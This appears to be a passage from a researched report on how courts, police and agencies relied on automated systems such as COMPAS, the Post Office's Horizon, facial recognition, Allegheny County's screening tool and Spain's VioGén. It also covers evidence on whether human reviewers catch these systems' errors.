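In 2013, Wisconsin police arrested Eric Loomis in a car that had been used in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, because Northpointe kept the weights secret, the scores described groups of people rather than him individually, and the tool took his sex into account.

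The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in July 2016. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The trial judge had done so, and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

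The court also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to include written warnings to the judge that the weights are a trade secret, that the score is based on group data, that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minorities, that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that the developers did not design the tool for sentencing.

These warnings identify real problems but give a judge no way to correct for them. A judge who reads that a tool may overstate the risk for minority defendants still does not know by how much, or whether it did so for the person in court. The limits on using the score are also hard to enforce, because the score can influence a judge who cites other reasons for the sentence.

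On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers behind his score, since they came from public records and his own replies. A year later, in the Houston teachers' case, Judge Smith took the stricter view that being unable to check the calculation could itself be unfair. The OxRec error supports the stricter view, because an officer could have entered all 13 answers correctly, and a suspect could have confirmed them all, without either discovering that the software had applied the wrong formula.

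## Why were computer outputs accepted as proof of crime?

The Wisconsin court that allowed COMPAS scores at sentencing warned judges about the scores' limits. British prosecutors, by contrast, presented figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, as fact, and courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on them. In the United States, police have arrested people because facial recognition software flagged their faces as similar to a suspect's.

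In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system supplied by ICL Pathway (later part of Fujitsu), in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, recorded every sale and payment in Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If they counted less, the branch had a shortfall. The Post Office made many sub-postmasters repay the difference and prosecuted others itself, although it was also the supposed victim.

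### How Horizon created a £24,000 shortfall

In October 2015 a sub-postmistress moved £8,000 in cash from her main branch to a smaller one at Dalmellington in Scotland. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so the smaller branch appeared to be missing £24,000 that had never existed.

In *Duplicate Remittances*, an internal Fujitsu report, Jenkins (2015) traced the fault to the way the software handled unfinished tasks. If a terminal logged someone out partway through a start-of-day task, the software left that task on a list of unfinished work. When the next user recorded a cash delivery and pressed Enter to finish, the software treated the delivery as incomplete because the list was not empty. It recorded the delivery again each time the user pressed Enter.

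Fujitsu searched about six months of data and found eight more cases. In some of them, staff had apparently assumed that they had mistyped the amount. Jenkins thought the fault had probably existed since 2010. Nobody was convicted over the Dalmellington incident, which came after the Post Office stopped bringing Horizon prosecutions in 2013. But it shows how a branch with honest staff could appear to have lost a large sum.

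### Why branch staff could not trace the errors

A careful sub-postmistress could find the Dalmellington duplicates, because all four deliveries were in the branch's transaction log. Other bugs were harder to detect. Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge who heard the sub-postmasters' claim against the Post Office, examined 29 alleged faults, including these three:

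| Bug | Years | What went wrong | Why staff could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callendar Square | 2000–2010 | Records failed to copy properly, so Horizon could enter a transfer of cash within a branch twice | Nobody told sub-postmasters that the bug existed |
| Receipts and payments mismatch | 2010 | A discrepancy vanished from the branch's screen but stayed in the central accounts | The final balance carried no explicit warning |
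| Suspense account | 2010–2013 | Horizon failed to delete temporary data and reused it a year later | The cause lay in the previous year's accounts |

Fujitsu staff knew about the software problem behind the Callendar Square bug long before it was fixed. In February 2006 one of them, Anne Chambers, wrote that it "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

The Post Office argued that many of these effects were temporary because it later corrected the accounts. But a correction depended on someone identifying the error. If nobody did, the sub-postmaster still had to repay the money or face prosecution. Both sides' technical experts agreed that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies, and the sub-postmasters' expert put the number at up to 29.

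### What remote access meant for the evidence

The Post Office usually responded to the mismatch bug by sending branches a correction. Fraser records one case in which Fujitsu itself inserted the correction into the branch's accounts. This repaired an error, but it also showed that someone outside a branch could alter its records.

That matters because a theft case based on Horizon depended on inferring that money was missing and that someone in the branch was responsible. If Fujitsu could also add entries, prosecutors needed evidence of who had made each one. A single helpful correction does not show that remote changes caused other shortfalls, but a defendant who didn't know such changes were possible had no reason to ask for the records that would rule them out.

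Fujitsu also kept an audit trail, which was the basis for evidence about how Horizon had behaved. Jenkins pointed out that the Dalmellington duplicates were clearly visible in it. He had made a similar point about the suspense account bug in 2013, writing that the trail was not corrupt because it held the incorrect amount that Horizon had used. He was right about the trail, but an intact trail proves only what Horizon recorded, which at Dalmellington was four deliveries of cash when there had been one.

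### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the record (PROBabLE Futures, 2025). Parliament repealed section 69 in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present position to that Act. Horizon's installation began the same year.

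According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), a defendant need only show that the software may have been faulty to rebut the presumption, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. But sub-postmasters needed specific evidence to do this, and Fujitsu held the error reports. They often had only an unexplained shortfall, which the prosecution was already presenting as evidence of dishonesty. PROBabLE Futures cites sub-postmasters' inability to rebut the presumption as a reason to put the burden of proving reliability back on the prosecution.

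Courts have a practical reason for some presumption of this kind. They constantly use bank statements and phone records that nobody disputes, and calling an expert to vouch for each one would be slow and expensive. But the presumption works badly when one side holds all the information about faults and has an interest in denying them.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), and the consultation closed that April. In September 2026 the consultation page still showed no outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

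EWI explains that the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not data that a device only captures or records. The Horizon case shows that this distinction could be hard to draw. Software calculated the £24,000 shortfall, but a prosecutor could describe the four deliveries behind it as recorded data. If the exemption covered the transaction log, the reform might not apply to the records that were wrong.

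### From shortfall to guilty plea

Many Horizon defendants pleaded guilty, so no court tested the computer evidence against them. According to Volume 1 of the public inquiry's report (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025), the Post Office often charged people with both theft and false accounting, the crime of falsifying financial records. A theft conviction would probably mean immediate imprisonment, whereas someone who admitted false accounting could hope for a suspended or community sentence. Wyn Williams, the retired judge leading the inquiry, had little doubt that many lawyers advised their clients to plead guilty to the lesser charge. That plea meant the Post Office did not have to prove at trial that any money was missing.

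The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people using Horizon evidence, and that at least 50 to 60 more were prosecuted but not convicted. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a lower total of more than 900 convictions. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports more than 700 convicted branch managers, which may exclude other staff. About 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*.

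The harm went beyond prosecutions. The Post Office suspended thousands of sub-postmasters, and by mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible to claim redress. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams could not establish the cause of these deaths but thought a connection was a real possibility.

The rise in convictions could itself have prompted questions. Mayer Brown reports 90 in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, and more than 50 a year from 1999 to 2015. Better accounting might have exposed thefts that paper records had hidden, but in that case investigators should often have been able to trace the money.

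### The 2019 judgments and the unfinished inquiry

About 555 claimants took the Post Office to the High Court. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser accepted their main contentions in two judgments, one on their contracts and the other on the Horizon computer system. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020), written by lawyers for the claimants, summarises the second judgment as finding numerous problems with the system. The Post Office agreed to pay £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. Courts began quashing convictions in 2020, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the rest at once.

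Volume 1 of the inquiry's report mainly covers the effects on victims and their compensation, but it also includes preliminary findings about who knew of Horizon's faults. Some Fujitsu employees discovered before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses and gains. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known this, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". "Knew or should have known" covers both people who hid a fault and people who failed to ask about it. The Robodebt inquiry made this distinction for each person.

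Williams left the evidence for these findings to a later volume. The rest of the report will set out who knew what and when, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *End of year newsletter* (2025). The inquiry had published none of it by the end of November 2026, including its conclusions about individual executives and lawyers. The delay is partly because people facing criticism have a right to respond before publication. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reports that this process was not due to finish before 31 August. The final report is expected in early 2027, according to UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, which cites the BBC.

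The inquiry cannot decide whether anyone is criminally liable. Rowe reports that a separate police investigation is focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them by November 2026. Its commander, Stephen Clayman, said earlier in 2026 that he would need 210 investigators to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, but in November he had 135. Police will give a timetable only after the inquiry publishes its final report.

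### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Facial recognition software ranks the photos in a database by how similar they are to a picture of a suspect. A "93% match" is a similarity score, not a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person.

Software that rarely makes mistakes can still return many false matches when it searches a large database. Suppose police search 20 million photos, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. The search will return about 20 innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds them, one of about 21 matches is correct. If the culprit is not in it, all of the matches are wrong, however high their scores.

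Robert Dillon's case shows how a possible match can become an identification. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen. A facial recognition search using these grainy pictures listed Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away, among the possible matches. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that his match score was 93%.

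Dillon's lawsuit, filed in June 2026, alleges that the investigating officer treated the facial recognition result as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. The restaurant's manager had recognised the man police were looking for as a regular customer. That man had collected an order placed in advance, which probably left a payment record, but according to the lawsuit, police never asked for it. They arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

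### Why a photo line-up is weak confirmation

Police often show a witness the matched person's photo alongside several others. The software has already selected someone who resembles the culprit. The other photos show people who resemble the matched person, and they may look less like the culprit. An honest witness can therefore easily choose the wrong person, and that choice looks like independent evidence even though it depends on the software's match.

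This appears to have happened to Jalil Richardson. After a man sold a stolen car in Jacksonville in April 2025, facial recognition software rated Richardson an 85% match for the seller. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up shown to the buyer and the buyer's brother. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He was held for 86 days before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, and he says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denies that facial recognition was the deciding factor.

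Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software matched surveillance footage of a watch theft to his old driving-licence photo. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then seemed to confirm the match by picking him out of a photo line-up. Detroit police also wrongly arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023. Under the June 2024 settlement of Williams' lawsuit, they may not arrest someone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up, and need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The settlement also required training and an audit of earlier cases in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

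Elsewhere, written policies have not reliably prevented such arrests. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away, and she spent six months in jail. She alleges in a lawsuit, summarised in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, that state policy already prohibited officers from relying only on a face match. Police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

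In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled that the Constitution bars police from arresting someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Alain Vizcay Osorio, who brought the suit, was arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 and later showed that he had not been at the bank. Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's claim against the detective, but has not decided whether the detective relied on the face recognition match alone.

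The American Civil Liberties Union has identified at least 15 such arrests since 2019. The true number may be higher, because a wrongly matched person without an alibi may never be cleared. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches police ran.

### No crime, or the wrong person

In the Post Office and facial recognition cases, investigators treated a computer result as settled and left the accused to disprove it. This was easier in the American facial recognition cases, because someone had stolen a watch or sold a stolen car, and an innocent person could show they had been elsewhere. For many sub-postmasters, Horizon was the only evidence of a crime. No theft had taken place, so an alibi could not clear them. This helps explain why Horizon's errors went uncorrected for so much longer.

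English courts presumed that Horizon's output was correct, whereas police policies in North Dakota and Florence, Kentucky, treated a face match as only a lead. Officers there allegedly gave the match more weight than those policies allowed.

Horizon was an accounting ledger and would have shown no false shortfalls if it had worked correctly. Facial recognition software searches for similar faces, so it will sometimes rank an innocent person as the closest match even when it works as designed.

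## Does a human check catch the system's mistakes?

Organisations often answer criticism of an automated system by saying that a person makes the final decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions says this about benefit reviews, and Workday says it about hiring. Experiments and field studies give mixed evidence on whether that person catches the system's mistakes. Reviewers seem to do best when they know something about the case that the software does not.

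### Measuring automation bias

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot relies on automated alerts and stops looking for other signs of trouble. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient does not need. People can also show algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice, often because they have seen the system make a mistake.

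How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of automation bias, because they should agree when the system is right. A better test is to give people wrong advice and compare their decisions with those of people who got no advice, or who got the same advice from a human expert.

Reviewers can also spoil correct results. If the system gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong results but spoils a share *s* of the right ones, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

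*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

The check therefore reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and two reviewers check all of them:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results corrected | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Right results spoiled | 18 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Wrong final decisions | 78 | 105 |
| Agreement with the system | 94.2% | 91.5% |

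Both reviewers catch the same number of mistakes and agree with the system more than 90% of the time, but reviewer B leaves more errors than the system made alone, because B overturns more right results than wrong ones. If the system is wrong in one case out of ten, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one to reduce the number of errors. The required ratio rises as the system gets more accurate.

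### Experiments with officials and professionals

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published the results of three Dutch experiments in 2023. Participants evaluated teachers using a prediction of performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and told others it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

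The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from software or a person. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it did not find this selective acceptance either. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that this had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal. Comparing responses to software with responses to a human expert would also fail to detect people who defer too readily to both.

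Other experiments have found that people are poor at recognising bad advice. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could neither identify nor improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations.

The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would stop a tool from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They trained models on the results to predict who would perform well. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one person from each of 12 pairs of these participants for a job or a loan, and paid them according to how a chosen participant had performed.

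One group of professionals had no advice. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models equally often, and not very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by following either model. But even this weak influence changed who was at a disadvantage:

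| Advice | Effect of gender on choices |
|---|---|
| None | Favoured women |
| Fair model | No clear preference |
| Generic model | Favoured men |

The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The professionals' own preferences influenced their decisions about as much with advice as without it, so the model's bias did not simply replace theirs. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy research unit, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

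The experiment was a hard test of oversight because the professionals saw the same facts about each applicant as the models did. In a real job interview, a recruiter might learn something that is missing from the software's data. The experiment also put only a few euros at stake.

Advice from language models may have a stronger effect. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* describes *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with racially biased recommendations, and reports that they reproduced the bias almost perfectly. OwnYourAI sells AI services, so its summary is weaker evidence than the study's own data. But the contrast with the Commission's 55% suggests that the rate at which people follow advice may not be fixed.

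### Judges who receive risk scores

Judges have more authority than most people who review automated results. In Kentucky, a court officer calls a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, describes the case, and waits a few minutes for a decision on bail. From March 2011, the officer could also report a risk level from a new 12-question checklist. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. A score of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high.

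In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The risk checklist stayed the same, and judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates the recommendation's effect from about 131,000 bail decisions. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from about 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

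Part of this increase could have come from the risk levels themselves, because the law also required judges to consider them and some judges may not have done so before. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, she estimated that the recommendation alone caused an increase of 30% to 40% among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

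The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant, so Albright looked for an explanation in the consequences for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If the judge keeps someone in jail who would have behaved well, nobody can. In a simplified version of her model, the judge requires money bail if

*mM* > *dD*

- *m* is the chance that the defendant, if released without money bail, will miss court or be arrested again.
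- *M* is the cost to the judge of being blamed for that.
- *d* is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail.
- *D* is the cost to the judge of jailing them.

Suppose *m* is 20%, *M* is 10, *d* is 50% and *D* is 3. The judge's expected loss is then 2 from release and 1.5 from money bail, so the judge requires money. If the recommendation lowers *M* to 6 by letting the judge share the blame, the expected loss from release falls to 1.2 and the judge chooses release, although the defendant is as risky as before. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature.

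The data fit this explanation but do not rule out others, such as judges feeling obliged to respect the legislature's wishes. Either way, staff who often agree with a system may not trust its predictions. In slides on the same research, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Judges' discretion can therefore add to the disparities already in a score.

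Changing bail decisions may still have little effect on the number of people in jail. A policy brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms using risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright's finding is compatible with this because she measured whether judges required money bail, and some defendants would have paid it and gone home anyway.

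In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In the 2019 version of the study, they reported that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

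These departures were not necessarily mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac think they suggest that judges had aims besides reducing reoffending. For example, a judge might treat a defendant's youth as a reason for mercy even if young people reoffend more often. Such leniency can be defensible, but it weakens any claim that giving judges more accurate predictions will by itself reduce crime.

### How Allegheny County's screeners corrected wrong scores

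The best evidence that staff can catch a system's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a statistical model has used county records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and has given screeners a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or above, the software marks the investigation as mandatory, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

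After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation could miss parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores shown to screeners and the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding cases where the law or an open investigation had already settled the decision.

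| What screeners saw | What the correct score was | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Mandatory investigation | Any | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation | Below the mandatory level | 57% |

The screeners did take the tool into account. After its launch, they investigated 71% of cases whose correct score was at the mandatory level, up from 58% before, while the share of all reports investigated stayed at about 45%. But they investigated these highest-risk cases at about the same rate even when the fault had lowered the score for removal by more than 12 points.

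The results of the investigations support the screeners' judgement. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those the software had scored too low and in 15% of the others. This evidence is not fully independent, since the same details of a call could persuade both a screener and the social worker who later visited the family.

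De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners heard the call, and they had the access and time to look up the family's correct history in the county's records, even when the tool had treated it as zero. They had also made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it. Staff hired later might not develop this skill.

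Screeners showed little sign, however, of correcting families' scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They still investigated 57% of the cases that the software had wrongly marked as mandatory. The fault usually changed scores only slightly, and the researchers could not assign wrong scores at random, so the study cannot show which working conditions led screeners to correct errors.

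The screeners also seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the software had a fault, so the same error could continue in other families' cases. The tool showed them only a score, not the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the data might have helped screeners discover the missing histories, but it might also have led them to trust the displayed data and stop checking the original records.

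### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Spain's Interior Ministry has used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. Police enter information about the case, and the software assigns a risk level from negligible to extreme, which helps determine how much protection she receives. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low.

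Human checks seldom catch the system's mistakes. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a republished New York Times investigation, quotes officials as saying that police accept the algorithm's score about 95% of the time. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, reported the same figure from limited data, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022).

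According to the ministry, 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. Current or former partners killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment, and ABC News puts the count at 274. The Star reports that the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk, out of 98 whose killings were examined in a judicial review.

A low rating followed by a death was not necessarily unreasonable, because low risk is not zero risk. The 55 deaths also have to be compared with the number of women given low ratings. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that in 2021 only one in seven women who sought police protection received it, and attributes this to low scores. If one in seven women in the period of the judicial review had a rating of medium or above, and they accounted for the other 43 deaths,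 they were nearly five times as likely to be killed as women with lower ratings. The score would then help identify women in greater danger, even though most of the deaths were in the much larger group that received less protection.

The 95% acceptance rate limits how many of the system's mistakes officers can correct, though it does not prove automation bias. If officers raised the level for five of every 100 women rated at low risk, and all five were among the 14 who would otherwise report further harm, they would still miss nine.

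Police officers using VioGén meet the woman and can learn things that its questionnaire leaves out, but they may not know how to interpret what they learn. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few police staff have training in gender-based violence and that some rely blindly on the software. It also describes VioGén's performance as reasonable and says that hardly anyone thinks women would be safer without the system.

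The woman herself could be a valuable check, since she may know about a threat or a change in her partner's behaviour that the officer did not record. However, Eticas found that only 35% of the women it interviewed had learned their score. A woman who does not know that police rated her risk as low has no reason to challenge the rating.

Outsiders also have little access to the system. In 2018 the ministry did not approve Eticas's offer of a free, confidential audit of VioGén, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Eticas relied instead on interviews and public information, so its findings may not represent all cases. The criminologist Juanjo Medina Ariza told The Markup that published research on VioGén was fairly positive, but critics point out that people who worked on the tool with the government did much of that research.

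Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén, told ABC News that the technology needed continual improvement and that all the institutions involved had to improve together, because a woman's risk varies over time. That is a fair reason not to blame every death on the software. But officers also need to be ready to depart from a score when circumstances change, which makes their 95% acceptance rate harder to dismiss.

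### Can a human check make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring a human check can do harm. He cites evidence that police follow incorrect algorithmic advice even when they are free to reject it, and that American judges often reject such advice but usually make worse decisions when they do. He argues that if people cannot perform the check, the requirement gives the public a false sense of security and makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. It also lets an agency blame the employee who approved a result instead of the leaders who chose the system.

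The Dutch probation case fits part of this argument. The officers' judgement did not stop the errors in the risk scores, and it made the effect of those errors harder to trace.

Allegheny County's screeners checked the system's output fairly well, so Green's claim that people cannot do this is too strong as a general rule. Walter concludes more narrowly that organisations should rely on human oversight only where they have evidence that it prevents harm in that use. Organisations would then have to test their reviewers as well as their software.

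Defenders of algorithms reply that people are inconsistent and biased without them too. In the Commission's experiment, professionals who received no advice favoured women and German applicants. Albright cites a larger study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who estimated that letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial could reduce the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. If so, judges were jailing many people who posed less risk than others they released.

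That estimate comes from a simulation, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Researchers have to infer it from similar defendants who were released, but a judge may have jailed someone because of a danger that the data do not record. Crime and jail numbers also omit other important things, such as whether a defendant can understand and challenge the decision.

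Kleinberg and colleagues' estimate assumes that the algorithm makes the decisions, but judges nearly always make the final decision, and the Virginia study suggests that much of the expected benefit can disappear when they do. The bail research is a good argument against assuming that human judgement is better, but it does not show that combining a person with an algorithm preserves the strengths of both. Removing the person is also risky, because nobody could then have corrected Allegheny County's wrong scores.

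### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it can check the arithmetic but has little basis for noticing a missing or misleading fact. Allegheny County's screeners had the call and the original records. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had only the facts available to the model. Some of them said in interviews that they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than software could, but the experiment gave them no chance to do so. Reviewers also need enough training to understand the extra information, which many Spanish police officers apparently lacked.

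De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance. *Computer Says No* (2021), a review of research on decision-support software, reports that reducing the mental load on staff lowers automation bias. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, an employee can check 21 in a seven-hour day. If a manager expects 60, the employee has seven minutes for each and will probably have to accept most results without reading the whole file.

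Human reviewers need the authority to correct the mistakes they find. Australia's aged-care assessors could recognise a wrong result but had no power to replace it. That authority can be limited. Allegheny County's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory investigation, and they still rejected about a third.

*Computer Says No* reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and rely less on automation. Albright's research shows how accountability can also have the opposite effect. If staff are blamed for a bad outcome only when they departed from the system, following it is safer for them even when they think it is wrong. She quotes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting someone go after a system had rated them high risk. Staff can disagree more freely if their employer judges them on the evidence they had and the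 care they took, and asks them to explain accepting a doubtful result as well as rejecting one.

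## Why did leaders carry on after the warnings?

Employees noticed mistakes, and lawyers, tribunal members, academics and the people affected also warned about several of these systems, but leaders kept them running. Leaders may have been unable to understand the systems, or they may have had reasons not to ask about systems they could have understood. Or so many people may have shared responsibility that nobody felt obliged to act.

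These explanations can overlap, but they predict different findings. If leaders could not understand the system, official reviewers should mostly blame technical complexity. If leaders had reasons not to ask questions, the reviews should describe pressures such as savings targets. If responsibility was divided, reviewers should have trouble saying whose job it was to stop the system.

### What six official reviews blamed

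The table compares six reviews that looked for causes. "Yes" means the review itself names the cause. A dash may mean only that the reviewers did not look for it.

| Review | Law unchecked or misunderstood | Not validated | Savings targets | Staff unable to see or correct results | Complaints or appeals disregarded | Watchdogs misled or weak | Unclear ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
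| Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Tweede Kamer, childcare benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, job seekers' payments | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, aged care | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Office for Statistics Regulation, exam grades | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, OxRec | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |

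Some entries in the table are matters of judgement. Robodebt has a "yes" for staff because its designers wanted to keep staff out of the process as far as possible. The Dutch childcare inquiry has a "yes" for appeals because managers postponed dealing with objections to meet a savings target. It has a dash for staff, although Amnesty International reported that caseworkers could not see what had produced a score. The table leaves out the National Anti-Corruption Commission because including it would count Robodebt twice, and the Post Office inquiry because it has not yet published its findings on who knew what.

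Savings targets, disregarded complaints and weak watchdogs appear together in the Robodebt and childcare reviews. Unclear ownership appears only in the reviews of job seekers' payments and probation scores. This suggests that leaders had something to gain from continuing in the first two cases, while nobody was looking after the system in the other two.

Six reviews are too few to establish this pattern, and the fullest row comes from an inquiry with exceptional reach. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the Royal Commission's overview, the inquiry heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received more than 958,000 documents. The Dutch justice inspectorate, by contrast, examined software and interviewed five probation officers. An inquiry that questions ministers under oath is much more likely to learn about savings targets.

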